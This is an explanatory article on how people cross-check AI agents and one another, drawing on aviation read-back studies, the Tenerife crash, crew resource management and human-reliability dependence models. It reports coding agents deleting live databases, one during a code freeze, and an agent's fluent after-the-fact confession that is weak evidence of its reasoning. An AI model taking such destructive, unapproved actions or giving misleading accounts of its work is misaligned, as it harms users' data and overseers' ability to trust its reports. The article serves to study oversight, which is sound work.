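# Human cross-checking of AI agents: read-back, second-person verification, authority gradients and deference to automation

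## What a cross-check is and where the practice comes from

In a cross-check, one person confirms what another person or a machine has done or is about to do, while there is still time to correct it. Pilots confirm one another's switch settings, air traffic controllers listen as pilots repeat instructions back, and nurses check one another's drug doses. Users of AI agents now do something similar. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, and many agents ask a person to confirm certain actions before taking them. The reviewer is the person who checks, whether the work comes from an agent, another machine or a colleague. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of errors that the check detects.

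Suppose a programmer at a small firm asks an agent to clear out some old test accounts. The agent connects to the wrong database and prepares a command that would delete the live customer records. People have several chances to stop the deletion. The agent may first restate the task, and the programmer may notice that the restatement mentions customers instead of test accounts. The software may then show her a permission prompt, which asks her to approve or refuse the agent's next action, and she may notice that it names the live database. The firm may require a second engineer to sign off on any deletion. Anyone with doubts may also speak up.

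Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period that bars changes to running systems. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur who was testing it, said the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the cloud host's system carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it, so nobody at PocketOS had the chance to refuse. The host later said it had restored the data.

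### The kinds of check

In air traffic control, the pilot repeats an instruction to the controller who gave it, which is called the read-back. In the hear-back, the controller listens to the read-back and corrects any error in it. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, point out that the hear-back also gives controllers a chance to catch their own mistakes, since a controller who gave a wrong altitude hears it again when the pilot repeats it. The loop fails if the pilot gives no read-back, if the controller doesn't correct a wrong read-back, or if the controller misses his own error in a correct one. Cardosi and colleagues group this last failure with cases in which a pilot announces a mistaken intention and the controller does not object.

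An agent that restates its task before acting gives a kind of read-back. This is about as useful as the user's hear-back, which means checking the restatement for errors. The restatement also covers only the instruction, so an agent can restate it perfectly and then run a command that does something else.

A second person can check work in two ways. In an independent check, the second person works out the answer or inspects the work without knowing the first person's result. In its 2017 guidance on cockpit procedures, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, asks for one crew member to program the navigation computers before the flight and another to confirm the programming independently. In a primed check, the second person knows beforehand what to expect. A nurse who is asked "this is five milligrams, can you sign for it?" is making a primed check. So is a second engineer who gets the message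 "deleting old test accounts, OK?" and approves it. If he opens the database himself and looks at what the command would remove, he makes an independent check, though this takes several minutes. Permission prompts tend to lead to primed checks because they often include the agent's own description of the command.

In a challenge-and-response checklist, one person reads out each item, and another inspects it and answers aloud. The FAA prefers an answer that gives the actual setting. For example, the pilot should answer the challenge "Autobrake" with "RTO", the position for a rejected takeoff, because "set" or "checked" gives the other pilot little to compare with the switch. For the customer records, the challenge would be "Which database?" and the answer would have to name the database.

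The last kind of check is continuous. On an airliner, one pilot flies while the monitoring pilot watches the aircraft and the flying pilot, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The FAA describes this monitoring as potentially the last line of defence against an accident. It also warns that people find it hard to watch continuously for rare errors and often don't notice when their own monitoring has slipped. A programmer who lets an agent run and watches its log with partial attention is doing much the same job, usually without the training.

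### What weakens a check

A reviewer can see an error and still let it through. One reason is the authority gradient, the difference in rank or standing between two people, which affects how readily the junior person challenges the senior one. If the chief engineer has already approved a deletion, a new hire with doubts must weigh them against the chance of looking foolish.

Automation bias acts earlier, by affecting whether the reviewer looks at all. It means relying on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as over-reliance that can persist despite contrary evidence, and distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the programmer assumes the command is harmless because the agent gave no warning.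 A commission error is following a wrong machine instruction without checking it or despite other evidence, as when the agent recommends the deletion and she approves it although the prompt names the live database. Both errors can occur without AI. The paper cites the UK Post Office, where managers trusted a faulty accounting system over the evidence and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution.

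Adding reviewers does not increase protection in proportion to their number. Social loafing is putting in less effort when others share the task, as when the programmer skims the prompt because a second engineer will look at it later. Dependence is the degree to which one checker's miss makes the next checker's miss more likely. It can come from loafing, but also from two careful people reading the same misleading description.

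### The Tenerife collision

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 and a Pan American Boeing 747 collided on the runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, killing 583 people. It remains the deadliest accident in aviation. The cockpit and tower transcripts in the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* show the checks almost second by second.

Both aircraft had diverted there after a bomb went off at their destination. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so the tower sent both 747s along the runway. The KLM aircraft went to the far end and turned round to take off. The Pan Am crew were still taxiing down the same runway, looking for their exit, and low cloud hid both aircraft from the tower.

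The first check worked. The KLM copilot said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance", and the captain told him to ask for one. The controller replied with a clearance for the route to fly after takeoff. The message contained the word "takeoff" but did not give permission to take off. The copilot read the route back correctly and added what the transcript gives as "and we're now (at takeoff)". The captain opened the throttles before the copilot had finished speaking.

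The controller answered "Okay," and about two seconds later added, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you." The Pan Am crew radioed at the same moment that they were still taxiing down the runway, and the KLM crew heard the overlapping transmissions through a shrill noise. In the terms of Cardosi and colleagues, this was a failed hear-back, because a KLM pilot had announced a mistaken intention and the controller did not correct it. It would be harsh to call the controller careless, since hardly any of the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators understood that the KLM aircraft was taking off when they first listened to the tower tape together. The controller seems to have heard "we are now at takeoff position".

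The KLM crew had one more chance to avoid the collision. From their cockpit, they could hear the tower ask the Pan Am crew to report when they had left the runway, and the Pan Am crew agree. The KLM flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain hadn't caught the question, so the engineer repeated it, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" "Oh, yes," the captain said emphatically. Neither the engineer nor the copilot objected again. The aircraft collided about thirteen seconds later.

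The Spanish Secretary of Civil Aviation's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) identified the captain's actions as the fundamental cause. He took off without clearance, did not obey the "stand by", did not stop when the Pan Am crew reported that they were on the runway, and gave the flight engineer that emphatic answer. The report listed "inadequate language" among the contributing factors. It suggested that the other two men stayed silent "perhaps" because the captain's great prestige made such a large error hard to imagine. Investigators could not ask them, because everyone aboard the KLM aircraft died. The crew also faced worsening visibility and had little time to leave under a new Dutch law on duty hours, which exposed captains to possible prosecution. The authority gradient is the best-known explanation of that last exchange, and a plausible one, but the recording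 cannot confirm it or rule it out.

The investigators also found that the crew had kept up its checklists adequately, but this did not help. They recommended that crews comply exactly with clearances, that everyone use standard, unequivocal language, and that controllers avoid the word "take-off" in route clearances.

### Crew resource management

The flight engineer had understood the radio correctly, so better wording would not have helped him. His difficulty was with the captain, and airlines had long discouraged crew from correcting captains. Foushee's *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* cites one major airline's 1952 guidelines, which explicitly barred the first officer from correcting the captain's errors. It also cites a review of jet accidents worldwide between 1968 and 1976 that found more than 60 in which breakdowns in crew coordination played a significant role.

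Another accident followed in December 1978, when a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its crew dealt with a landing gear fault, then ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61* quotes the one clear warning. When the captain proposed another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer said this would "really run us low on fuel here". He did not press the point, and when the engines began to fail, the captain kept asking why. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, wrote in 1979 that in several earlier crashes, too, either the whole crew had fixed on one problem and stopped watching the flight, or the junior officers' input had not got through. It asked the FAA to press airlines for participative management by captains and assertiveness training for the rest of the crew.

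The remedy, training crews to share information and challenge one another, became known as crew resource management. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, trace its American roots to a 1979 NASA workshop, where researchers attributed most of the human error in air crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. United started the first comprehensive US programme in 1981. The programme borrowed heavily from seminars for corporate managers, and some pilots dismissed such courses as "charm school". The training was originally called cockpit resource management. "Crew" replaced "cockpit" in the later 1980s as the courses shifted their focus from individual style to the group. In the 1990s airlines extended the training to cabin staff, dispatchers and mechanics.

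Accounts differ on which crash prompted the practice. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) lists Tenerife among the examples at the NASA workshop, while the FAA points to Portland and to a 1972 crash in the Florida Everglades, where the crew was busy with a faulty indicator light and did not notice the aircraft descending. The series of similar accidents probably mattered more than any one of them. The FAA now advises airlines to specify in their procedures what the monitoring pilot should say, how assertively to say it, and when to take the controls, for instance after two challenges bring no response. How much these measures lead junior crew members to speak up is harder to establish than how the measures came about.

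### Checking an agent instead of a colleague

All of these practices assume that one person is checking another, who works at a human pace. At Tenerife, about 36 seconds passed between the release of the brakes and the collision, and the flight engineer asked his question about 21 seconds in. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A reviewer who monitors an agent the way a copilot monitors a captain will often see an action only after it has happened, so the check has to come before any action that can't be reversed.

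The number of checks makes this harder. A captain takes off once per flight, while a coding agent issues many commands, most of them harmless, and each may prompt the user for approval. The FAA warns about such long watches for rare errors, and researchers have begun to count how often users simply approve.

An agent's explanation can also be harder to judge than a colleague's. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent what had happened, and it produced a fluent confession: "I guessed instead of verifying." Live Science notes that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, so the confession is weak evidence of what went wrong. A fluent justification offered before the act deserves the same caution. People can mislead too, as the captain did with "Oh, yes", but colleagues who know each other can often hear a hesitation. An agent's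 description of a command may read as smoothly when the agent has guessed as when it has checked.

The agent is easier to check in one respect, because it has no rank. The programmer can refuse its request repeatedly without offending a superior or risking her job, so she has no obvious reason to feel the pressure that may have silenced the KLM crew when she disagrees with the agent. She still faces that pressure from the manager who wants the work finished by the evening. Automation bias does not depend on rank, so a programmer who is willing to contradict the agent may still never check the database to see whether she should.

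## How much a second check can add

A firm that doubts one programmer will look closely enough can ask a second engineer to approve the same commands. The gain depends on how many errors each misses and how often they miss the same ones.

### Two checkers who miss errors independently

Let N be the share of errors that a checker misses. Suppose an agent's commands contain 100 errors, and the programmer and the engineer each miss 30% of the errors that reach them. The programmer catches 70 and lets 30 through. If the engineer is as likely to spot one of those 30 as any other error, he catches 21 and 9 remain. The pair therefore misses N², or 9%, of the errors. A third reviewer like the other two would reduce that to 2.7%.

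This only works if the misses are independent, meaning that the engineer is no more likely to miss the errors the programmer missed than any others. Independence can fail even if the two never speak, because some errors are harder to spot, and the ones the programmer misses tend to be the hard ones. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each still misses 30% overall, but together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% of the total.

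### The dependence model

Analysts of nuclear accidents ran into this problem early, because multiplying small error rates together soon gives implausibly low failure rates. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) describe an operator who must open two neighbouring valves after maintenance, although the system works with only one open. If he forgets each valve once in 100 times and the errors are independent, he forgets both once in 10,000 times. But if he always forgets the second when he forgets the first, he leaves both shut once in 100 times. Swain and Guttmann write that full independence is "most unusual" when one person checks another's work.

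Their handbook, finalized in 1983, sorts dependence into five levels, each with a formula for the chance that the second checker misses an error that the first has missed.

| Dependence | Chance of a second miss | Pair misses if N = 30% | Pair misses if N = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 9% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 10% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 12% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 19.5% | 0.5% |
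| Complete | 1 | 30% | 1% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrite the five formulas as one. The chance of a second miss is a weighted average of N and certainty, with certainty weighted 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Low dependence is as if, one time in twenty, whatever fooled the first checker is bound to fool the second, and the rest of the time the second checker has the usual chance, N, of missing the error.

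Dependence between two reviewers does the most harm when both are good at catching errors. When each reviewer misses 30% of errors, low dependence raises the share that both miss only from 9% to 10%. When each misses 1%, low dependence makes the pair miss about six times as many errors as two independent reviewers would. Under high dependence, even an excellent second reviewer catches slightly less than half of the errors the first one misses.

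The weights are guesses by experienced people. Swain and Guttmann first tried dividing the scale into roughly equal quarters, but found the jump from zero to low dependence much too large. They also tried a logarithmic scale, which made joint failures look implausibly rare. They described the values they chose as interim and hoped that others would test their "speculations". According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades.

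Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure the weights by having student operators start up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, well above the handbook's low level. But each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the same student performed both actions, so no one was checking another person's work. The formulas are best used as a scale to describe how much a second check added, once someone has measured it. Researchers have since compared them with the results of nurses checking one another.

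### What creates dependence

Swain and Guttmann explain the levels of dependence with an income tax return. A taxpayer gives a tax firm a record of expenses that is wrong but believable. Even excellent accountants can't catch the error, because they have only that record to work from, so dependence is complete for errors in the record. If the taxpayer also works out the return at home, his arithmetic mistakes are independent of the firm's, so dependence is zero for those. The level of dependence between two checkers can thus vary with the kind of error. Similarly, a second engineer who reads only the agent's description of a command can't catch a believable error in that description.

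Shared methods and training have a similar effect. A taxpayer who adds up a column of figures twice from the top will probably repeat his mistake, and Swain and Guttmann assign high dependence to the two additions. Adding from the bottom the second time lowers it. Waiting a day makes the additions practically independent, but it helps much less when an instruction on the form is ambiguous, because whatever led him to misread it is still there. They expect dependence between two people to grow with similarity in training, status and responsibility. For example, two engineers who both learned that any database with "old" in its name is disposable will both approve deleting one.

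A second check depends on the first most directly when the checker sees the other person's answer. The checker then starts out believing the answer is right and has to find a reason to reject it. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a guide to a later method for estimating human error, traces dependence to a mistaken picture of the situation that carries over from one action to the next. Whaley and Kelly expect it when the checker stands at the operator's shoulder, when the two know and trust each other, and when the checker has no form to fill in. If the operator understood the situation and his hand merely slipped, the first error doesn't make a second more likely.

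New information, for instance from an alarm or a colleague who has not followed the discussion, can break the dependence, provided that people don't explain it away. Whaley and Kelly warn that a fresh crew or a long gap in time does not guarantee independence, because a whole organisation can share a mistaken belief. Under the method's rule for longer chains of checkers who work this closely, analysts should assume at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for the third. With N at 30%, three such checkers miss at least 7.8% of errors, compared with 2.7% if they were independent.

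Dependence can in principle also make a second check more effective. If the programmer always checks which database a command will touch and the engineer always checks which records, they may miss different errors, and the pair can then do better than N². Swain and Guttmann mention rivalry between workers as another cause, but leave such cases out of their model because they consider them rare in power plants.

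### Reviewers who reject correct work

A reviewer can also turn down work that was right. Let e be the share of a machine's outputs that are wrong, d the reviewer's catch rate, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Assume that the reviewer fixes every error he catches, and that every wrongful rejection puts an error where there was none. The final error rate is then

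e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

where e(1 − d) counts the errors that slip through and (1 − e)f counts those that the reviewer introduces. Without any review the error rate would be e. Review therefore helps only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs. If a machine is wrong 10% of the time, then in 10,000 outputs he removes 500 of the 1,000 errors and spoils 90 of the 9,000 correct outputs, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5.9%. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, he removes 50 of the 100 errors but spoils 99 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so the error rate rises from 1% to 1.49%. The check breaks even when the machine's error rate is f/(d + f), where d is the share of errors the reviewer catches and f is the share of correct outputs he wrongly rejects. In this example, that is about one error in 51 outputs.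 A firm that buys a better agent can pass this point without noticing, because its reviewer works as well as before.

Adding a second reviewer of the same kind, who may also reject outputs, reduces errors further with the less reliable machine and increases them further with the more reliable one. If the reviewers' misses and wrong rejections are both independent, together they catch 75% of errors and wrongly reject about 2% of correct outputs. The final error rate then falls from 5.9% to 4.3% for the machine that errs 10% of the time, but rises from 1.49% to 2.2% for the machine that errs 1% of the time. If their misses are highly dependent, the rate for the less reliable machine falls only to 5.5%.

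All of this assumes that a wrongful rejection does as much harm as a missed error. That is fair when a reviewer replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, or refuses something urgent, such as a drug dose or a security fix. But refusing a permission prompt usually leaves things as they were. If the programmer refuses a harmless deletion, the old test accounts stay until she looks again and approves it. The final error rate is then e(1 − d), or 0.5% for the better machine, and the only harm from the 99 wrongful rejections is lost time, a little over eight hours at five minutes each. In return, the check prevents 50 errors. Most firms would accept that exchange if even one of the 50 would have deleted the customer records.

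### Errors are harder to catch when they are rare

The formula treats d and f as fixed, but in experiments both change with how common errors are. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images, somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe illustrates the effect with 20 bags that contain weapons (WBUR, 2011). A typical searcher misses about four of them in a pile of 40 bags, and eight or nine when the same 20 are in a pile of 1,000.

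Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment in 2007 with people looking for a tool among other objects. Those who could not correct their answers missed 10% of tools when half of the displays contained one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in fifty did. As tools became rarer, these people became less willing to answer "present" at all, and their false alarm rate (the share of displays without a tool in which they reported one) fell from 0.70% to 0.06%.

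That shift makes sense if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. For a machine that errs 2% of the time, counting a false alarm as a wrongful rejection, the formula gives a final error rate of about 0.89% when the reviewer behaves as people did with common targets, and about 0.68% when the reviewer behaves as they did with rare ones. But missing more errors is a bad policy when a miss can destroy a database and a false alarm wastes five minutes.

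The basic finding replicates well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity (how well people tell targets from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence they want before answering "present"). When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before answering "present", but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals, such as radiologists and baggage screeners, did not differ reliably from novices.

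The size of the effect is less certain. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Few real jobs provide such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think these experiments may overstate the problem. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data to be included. However, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave their 60 participants no feedback, and those who searched for rarer targets still missed more of them.

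Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff argued that people often see the rare target but have already pressed the key for "absent". They let a second group of ten people take back their previous answer, and this group's misses fell from 27% to 10% when targets were rarest. Ten people are too few to show that rarity stopped mattering. In a 2009 experiment by Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, people still often missed some kinds of rare target when they could correct themselves. Dewis and colleagues instead attribute most of the effect to mind wandering, which they measured by asking participants after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about the search. If they are right, an undo button would help less than a shorter or more varied task.

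Evidence from working professionals supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. Cancer was rarer in the normal screening, but the special session also differed from a working day in its pace and in what the readers knew about it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening phone game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise,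 which would explain some of that gap.

These were all searches of pictures, and most took seconds. A reviewer of agent commands must read and understand text, so the percentages will not carry over, but the rarity of errors probably still puts pressure on the reviewer's criterion, in addition to any loss of vigilance over a long session. This pressure also weakens the case for a second reviewer. If N, each reviewer's miss rate, rises from 10% to 31%, as it did for Fleck and Mitroff's searchers, even an independent pair goes from missing 1% of errors to missing nearly 10%. The second reviewer also faces rarer errors than the first. If 1% of commands are wrong and the programmer stops 70% of those, only about 0.3% of the commands that reach the engineer are wrong. Pairing people did not solve the problem in the laboratory either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search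 performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together, and only one of the seven led people to find more of the rare targets.

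## Read-back: repeating an instruction so that errors can be heard

A controller listening to pilots' read-backs is searching for rare errors, since Cardosi and colleagues report that over 99% of read-backs are correct. Researchers have measured how often controllers catch these errors by reviewing recordings of ordinary radio traffic, so the catch rates reflect controllers' performance on the job.

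### The loop and where it fails

*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of read-back catching an error. A Lufthansa pilot asks to climb to flight level 380 (about 38,000 feet). The controller clears him to 370, but the pilot reads back "climb three eight zero", the level he had asked for. The controller notices, says "correction" and repeats the level, and the pilot reads back 370. The communication loop closes only with this last read-back, because the pilot could get the correction wrong just as he did the instruction.

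Controllers sometimes misspeak when giving an instruction, and they often speak too fast. Cardosi and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which the same controller gave the same complex clearances at two speeds. At 156 words a minute, 5% of the clearances led to a wrong read-back or a request to repeat, compared with 12% at 210 words a minute.

A pilot may read an instruction back wrongly, incompletely or not at all. One crew asked to fly direct to a navigation point. The controller answered "unable, direct", but the crew heard "when able, direct". The first officer replied with only the flight number, so the controller had no way of knowing that they had misheard. Correct numbers can also mislead if the pilot leaves out what they refer to. A controller told a pilot to turn left to a heading of 270 degrees, and the pilot answered "OK, leaving 310 for 270". The controller thought the pilot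 was changing heading from 310 to 270, but the pilot was descending from 31,000 to 27,000 feet and came too close to another aircraft.

The controller may be busy during the hear-back. One missed a wrong read-back while briefing the colleague taking over from him and listening to a supervisor. A controller may also catch one error and miss another. In another report to the same safety database, a pilot made two altitude mistakes in a single read-back, and the controllers caught the one about where to turn but not the one about how high to climb.

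Even a controller who notices an error may be unable to correct it. In one case, a pilot accepted a radio frequency change meant for another aircraft of the same airline, and switched before the controller could react. The pilot could then no longer hear him. Controllers also sometimes confirm errors. Helmke and colleagues describe a pilot who asks to fly to one waypoint, receives a clearance to another with a similar name, and reads back the one he asked for. The controller answers "roger" and repeats the pilot's version. The controller may have changed his mind or missed the difference, and nobody listening to the radio could tell which.

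### How many wrong read-backs controllers catch

In 1994 the FAA published an analysis of 48 hours of recordings from control towers at ten US airports, half from busy periods and half from moderately busy ones. A former controller and two pilots reviewed them and counted 8,444 substantive messages, such as clearances to land. They found 19 read-back errors, or about one in every 290 read-backs. Controllers caught 12 of the 19 errors (63%).

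With so few errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. A single scoring decision can also shift the estimate. One controller told a pilot who had just landed on runway 29 Right to cross 29 Left, and the pilot read back that he would cross 29 Right. The controller did not correct him. The analysts left this case out because the pilot was already on 29 Right and had presumably misspoken.

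Most of the accuracy on these tapes came from the pilots. There were only 19 errors in 8,444 messages, and controllers corrected 12 of them, which left seven uncorrected, or fewer than one per thousand messages. Pilots also asked controllers to repeat all or part of a message 78 times. The FAA counts each of these requests as an error averted, and they were more than six times as common as corrected read-backs.

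The tapes also leave out misunderstandings that nobody voiced. Pilots read back 28% of messages in full and 37% in part. They acknowledged another 27% with a word such as "roger" and 7% with a click of the microphone, so for about a third of the messages the controller had no read-back to check. The 63% catch rate applies only to wrong read-backs, so the rate for all misunderstandings must be lower.

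Catch rates differ a good deal between control positions. In the tape studies that Cardosi and colleagues bring together, en route controllers, who handle aircraft in cruise, corrected 89% of wrong read-backs, approach controllers 60% and ground controllers 50%. In a separate 1993 study cited by the FAA, Morrow, Lee and Rodvold found that approach controllers corrected only half. Helmke and colleagues suggest that controllers miss more errors when transmissions follow one another more quickly. That would fit the pattern, but researchers can't tell from the tapes what else a controller was doing when he missed an error.

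Longer messages cause more errors in some settings. En route, messages with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the read-back errors, so a long message was about eight times as likely as a shorter one to be read back incorrectly. The tower tapes show little sign of this. Pilots read back 80% of the tower messages with nine or more pieces of information, and none of those read-backs contained an error. According to the FAA, this is because long tower messages tend to follow standard procedures, so pilots know roughly what to expect. Cardosi and colleagues recommend no more than four instructions in one transmission.

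### Who the message was for

Each instruction is meant for a particular aircraft, which pilots identify by a call sign, usually the airline's name and the flight number. On the tower tapes, pilots answered 81 times with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and pilots or controllers corrected fewer than half of these discrepancies. Few of the corrections were explicit. In about six out of ten corrections, the controller began using the pilot's version, which is the right response if the controller had misspoken.

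Nearly all of these mismatches were harmless, because controllers also recognise a pilot by voice and by the aircraft's position. But in one case, flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were on final approach to the same runway, and the crew behind accepted the landing clearance meant for the crew in front. The aircraft in front landed without incident.

Hospital staff face the same problem when a laboratory telephones a test result to a ward. If the technician says the patient's potassium is 2.8 and the nurse hears 3.8, reading the number back exposes the mistake. But it won't reveal that the technician has opened the wrong patient's file. To catch that error, the nurse would also have to repeat the patient's name and date of birth, and the technician would have to compare them with the file.

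### Why later studies report far more errors

Two later tape studies scored read-back more strictly, which explains most of the apparent sharp decline in pilots' performance. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) analysed about 50 hours of recordings from the five busiest US approach control facilities. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) analysed 51 hours from five en route centres.

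| Recordings | What counts as a faulty read-back | Share of read-backs |
|---|---|---|
| Approach and departure, 2003–04 | Any wrong, swapped or missing element | 6.2% |
| Approach and departure, 2003–04 | The same, but allowing shortened numbers and some missing words | 1.3% |
| En route, 2006 | Any wrong, swapped or missing element, including words such as "point" | 71% |
| En route, 2006 | Wrong or swapped content only | 4.0% |

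In the en route study, reading back the frequency 119.25 without the word "point" counted as an error of omission. Nearly 98% of the read-backs with omissions lacked such a word. The two studies also sort omissions differently, so the 6.2% and the 71% cannot be compared with each other or with the rates from the 1990s.

The same caution applies to the corrections. In the approach and departure recordings, controllers left 665 of 723 errors uncorrected, but 461 of the errors were omissions, such as "eighty on the speed" for 180 knots, and controllers corrected only eight of those. They had little reason to correct more, since airliners don't fly approaches at 80 knots.

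Pilots read back a wrong number 128 times, and controllers corrected 38 of these errors, or 30%. They corrected 17 of 42 wrong radio frequencies, 6 of 32 wrong headings and 4 of 13 wrong altitudes. The 30% rate is well below the 60% in the earlier approach studies, and lenient scoring of missing words can't explain the difference. All of these recordings came from busy periods, which may have contributed. Prinzo and colleagues point out that controllers can see an aircraft's altitude and track on their displays, so some may have left a wrong read-back uncorrected because the aircraft was following the actual instruction. The tape studies suggest that controllers catch somewhere between a third and nine tenths of wrong values, depending on the position and the traffic.

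### Hearing what one expects

The FAA and Cardosi and colleagues attribute many of these errors to people hearing what they expect to hear. In one exchange on the tower tapes, the controller told a pilot to "change runway, one six left, cleared to land". The pilot read back a clearance to land on one six right, the runway he had been expecting. The controller had paused before the change but had not stressed it.

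After hundreds of correct read-backs, the controller also expects the next one to be correct and can easily miss a wrong digit in a familiar sentence. Controllers may also become less willing to report errors when errors are rare, as the searchers in the previous section did with rare targets. The tapes record only whether the controller spoke up, so they can't separate these two explanations.

Extra listeners don't help much if they share the same expectation. One crew expected runway 18 Right because an approach controller had told them to, and because of recent flights there during construction work on 18 Left. The next controller apparently cleared them for 18 Left. Everyone in the cockpit was wearing a headset and heard 18 Right. This is dependence in the nuclear handbook's sense, because the same expectation misled all of them. The captain's read-back of "18R" revealed the misunderstanding,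 and the tower then cleared them to land on 18 Right.

Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to stress any change from what they told the pilot to expect, for example by saying "runway 23 right, that's 23 right". They also suggest that controllers compare each read-back with their written notes on the flight. They don't think telling controllers to pay more attention helps, since planning the next action while carrying out the present one is part of the job.

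### Correct read-backs of wrong instructions

Sometimes the controller gives a wrong instruction and the pilot repeats it accurately. If the controller then fails to notice the mistake in the read-back, Cardosi and colleagues call it a type II hear-back error. They found 73 of these among 386 reports that pilots and controllers had sent to a US safety database. People choose which events to report, so the proportion does not show how common these errors are. The reports are more useful for showing how the errors happen.

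One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees when he meant 050, and didn't notice the mistake when the pilot read the heading back. Another cleared an aircraft down to flight level 240, "thinking all the time" that he had said 280. A third told one aircraft to descend to 4,000 feet when he meant to send a different aircraft to 5,000. About a third of the 73 reports describe aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow.

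These errors are hard to hear because the pilot correctly repeats what the controller said. A controller who listens for a difference between the instruction and the read-back finds none. To catch the error, he would have to compare the read-back with what he meant to say, but he already believes he said it. Comparing the read-back with written notes can help if the notes are right. One controller gave an aircraft an altitude meant for another and also typed the wrong altitude into the aircraft's label on his display, so the read-back, the instruction and the record all agreed.

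### Automatic monitors

Since controllers miss many wrong read-backs, engineers have tried to build software that also checks read-backs. The software has to find errors without raising so many false alarms that controllers start to ignore it. Helmke and colleagues aimed to detect at least half of all wrong read-backs, with no more than 10% of the alarms being false.

The second part of that target is much harder to meet than it looks, because most read-backs are correct. Suppose 1% of read-backs are wrong. Among 10,000 read-backs, a monitor that finds half of the errors raises 50 correct alarms. To keep false alarms to 10% of all alarms, it can raise only five false ones, so it must wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,700 of the correct read-backs. A tower prototype that Chen and colleagues described in 2017 would have flagged about one in ten read-backs, although only about 2% contained errors.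 More than 80% of its alarms would have been false, even if it had caught every error.

Later systems detect more errors. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) describes a speech-recognition monitor that detected 81% of read-back errors in real recordings from Icelandic en route airspace. That is slightly below the 89% that en route controllers caught unaided in the US studies, though the two rates come from different airspace and use different definitions of an error. Even a monitor with a lower rate would be useful if it caught errors that controllers tend to miss.

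Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested whether language models can detect faulty read-backs. They wrote 1,000 read-backs of real instructions, 700 of them faulty, and asked six models whether each was correct. Without special training, the models were right 71% to 79% of the time, while answering "faulty" every time would have scored 70%. Training three of the models on about 2,850 examples raised their accuracy to between 93% and 95%. All six are well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably score higher without special training.

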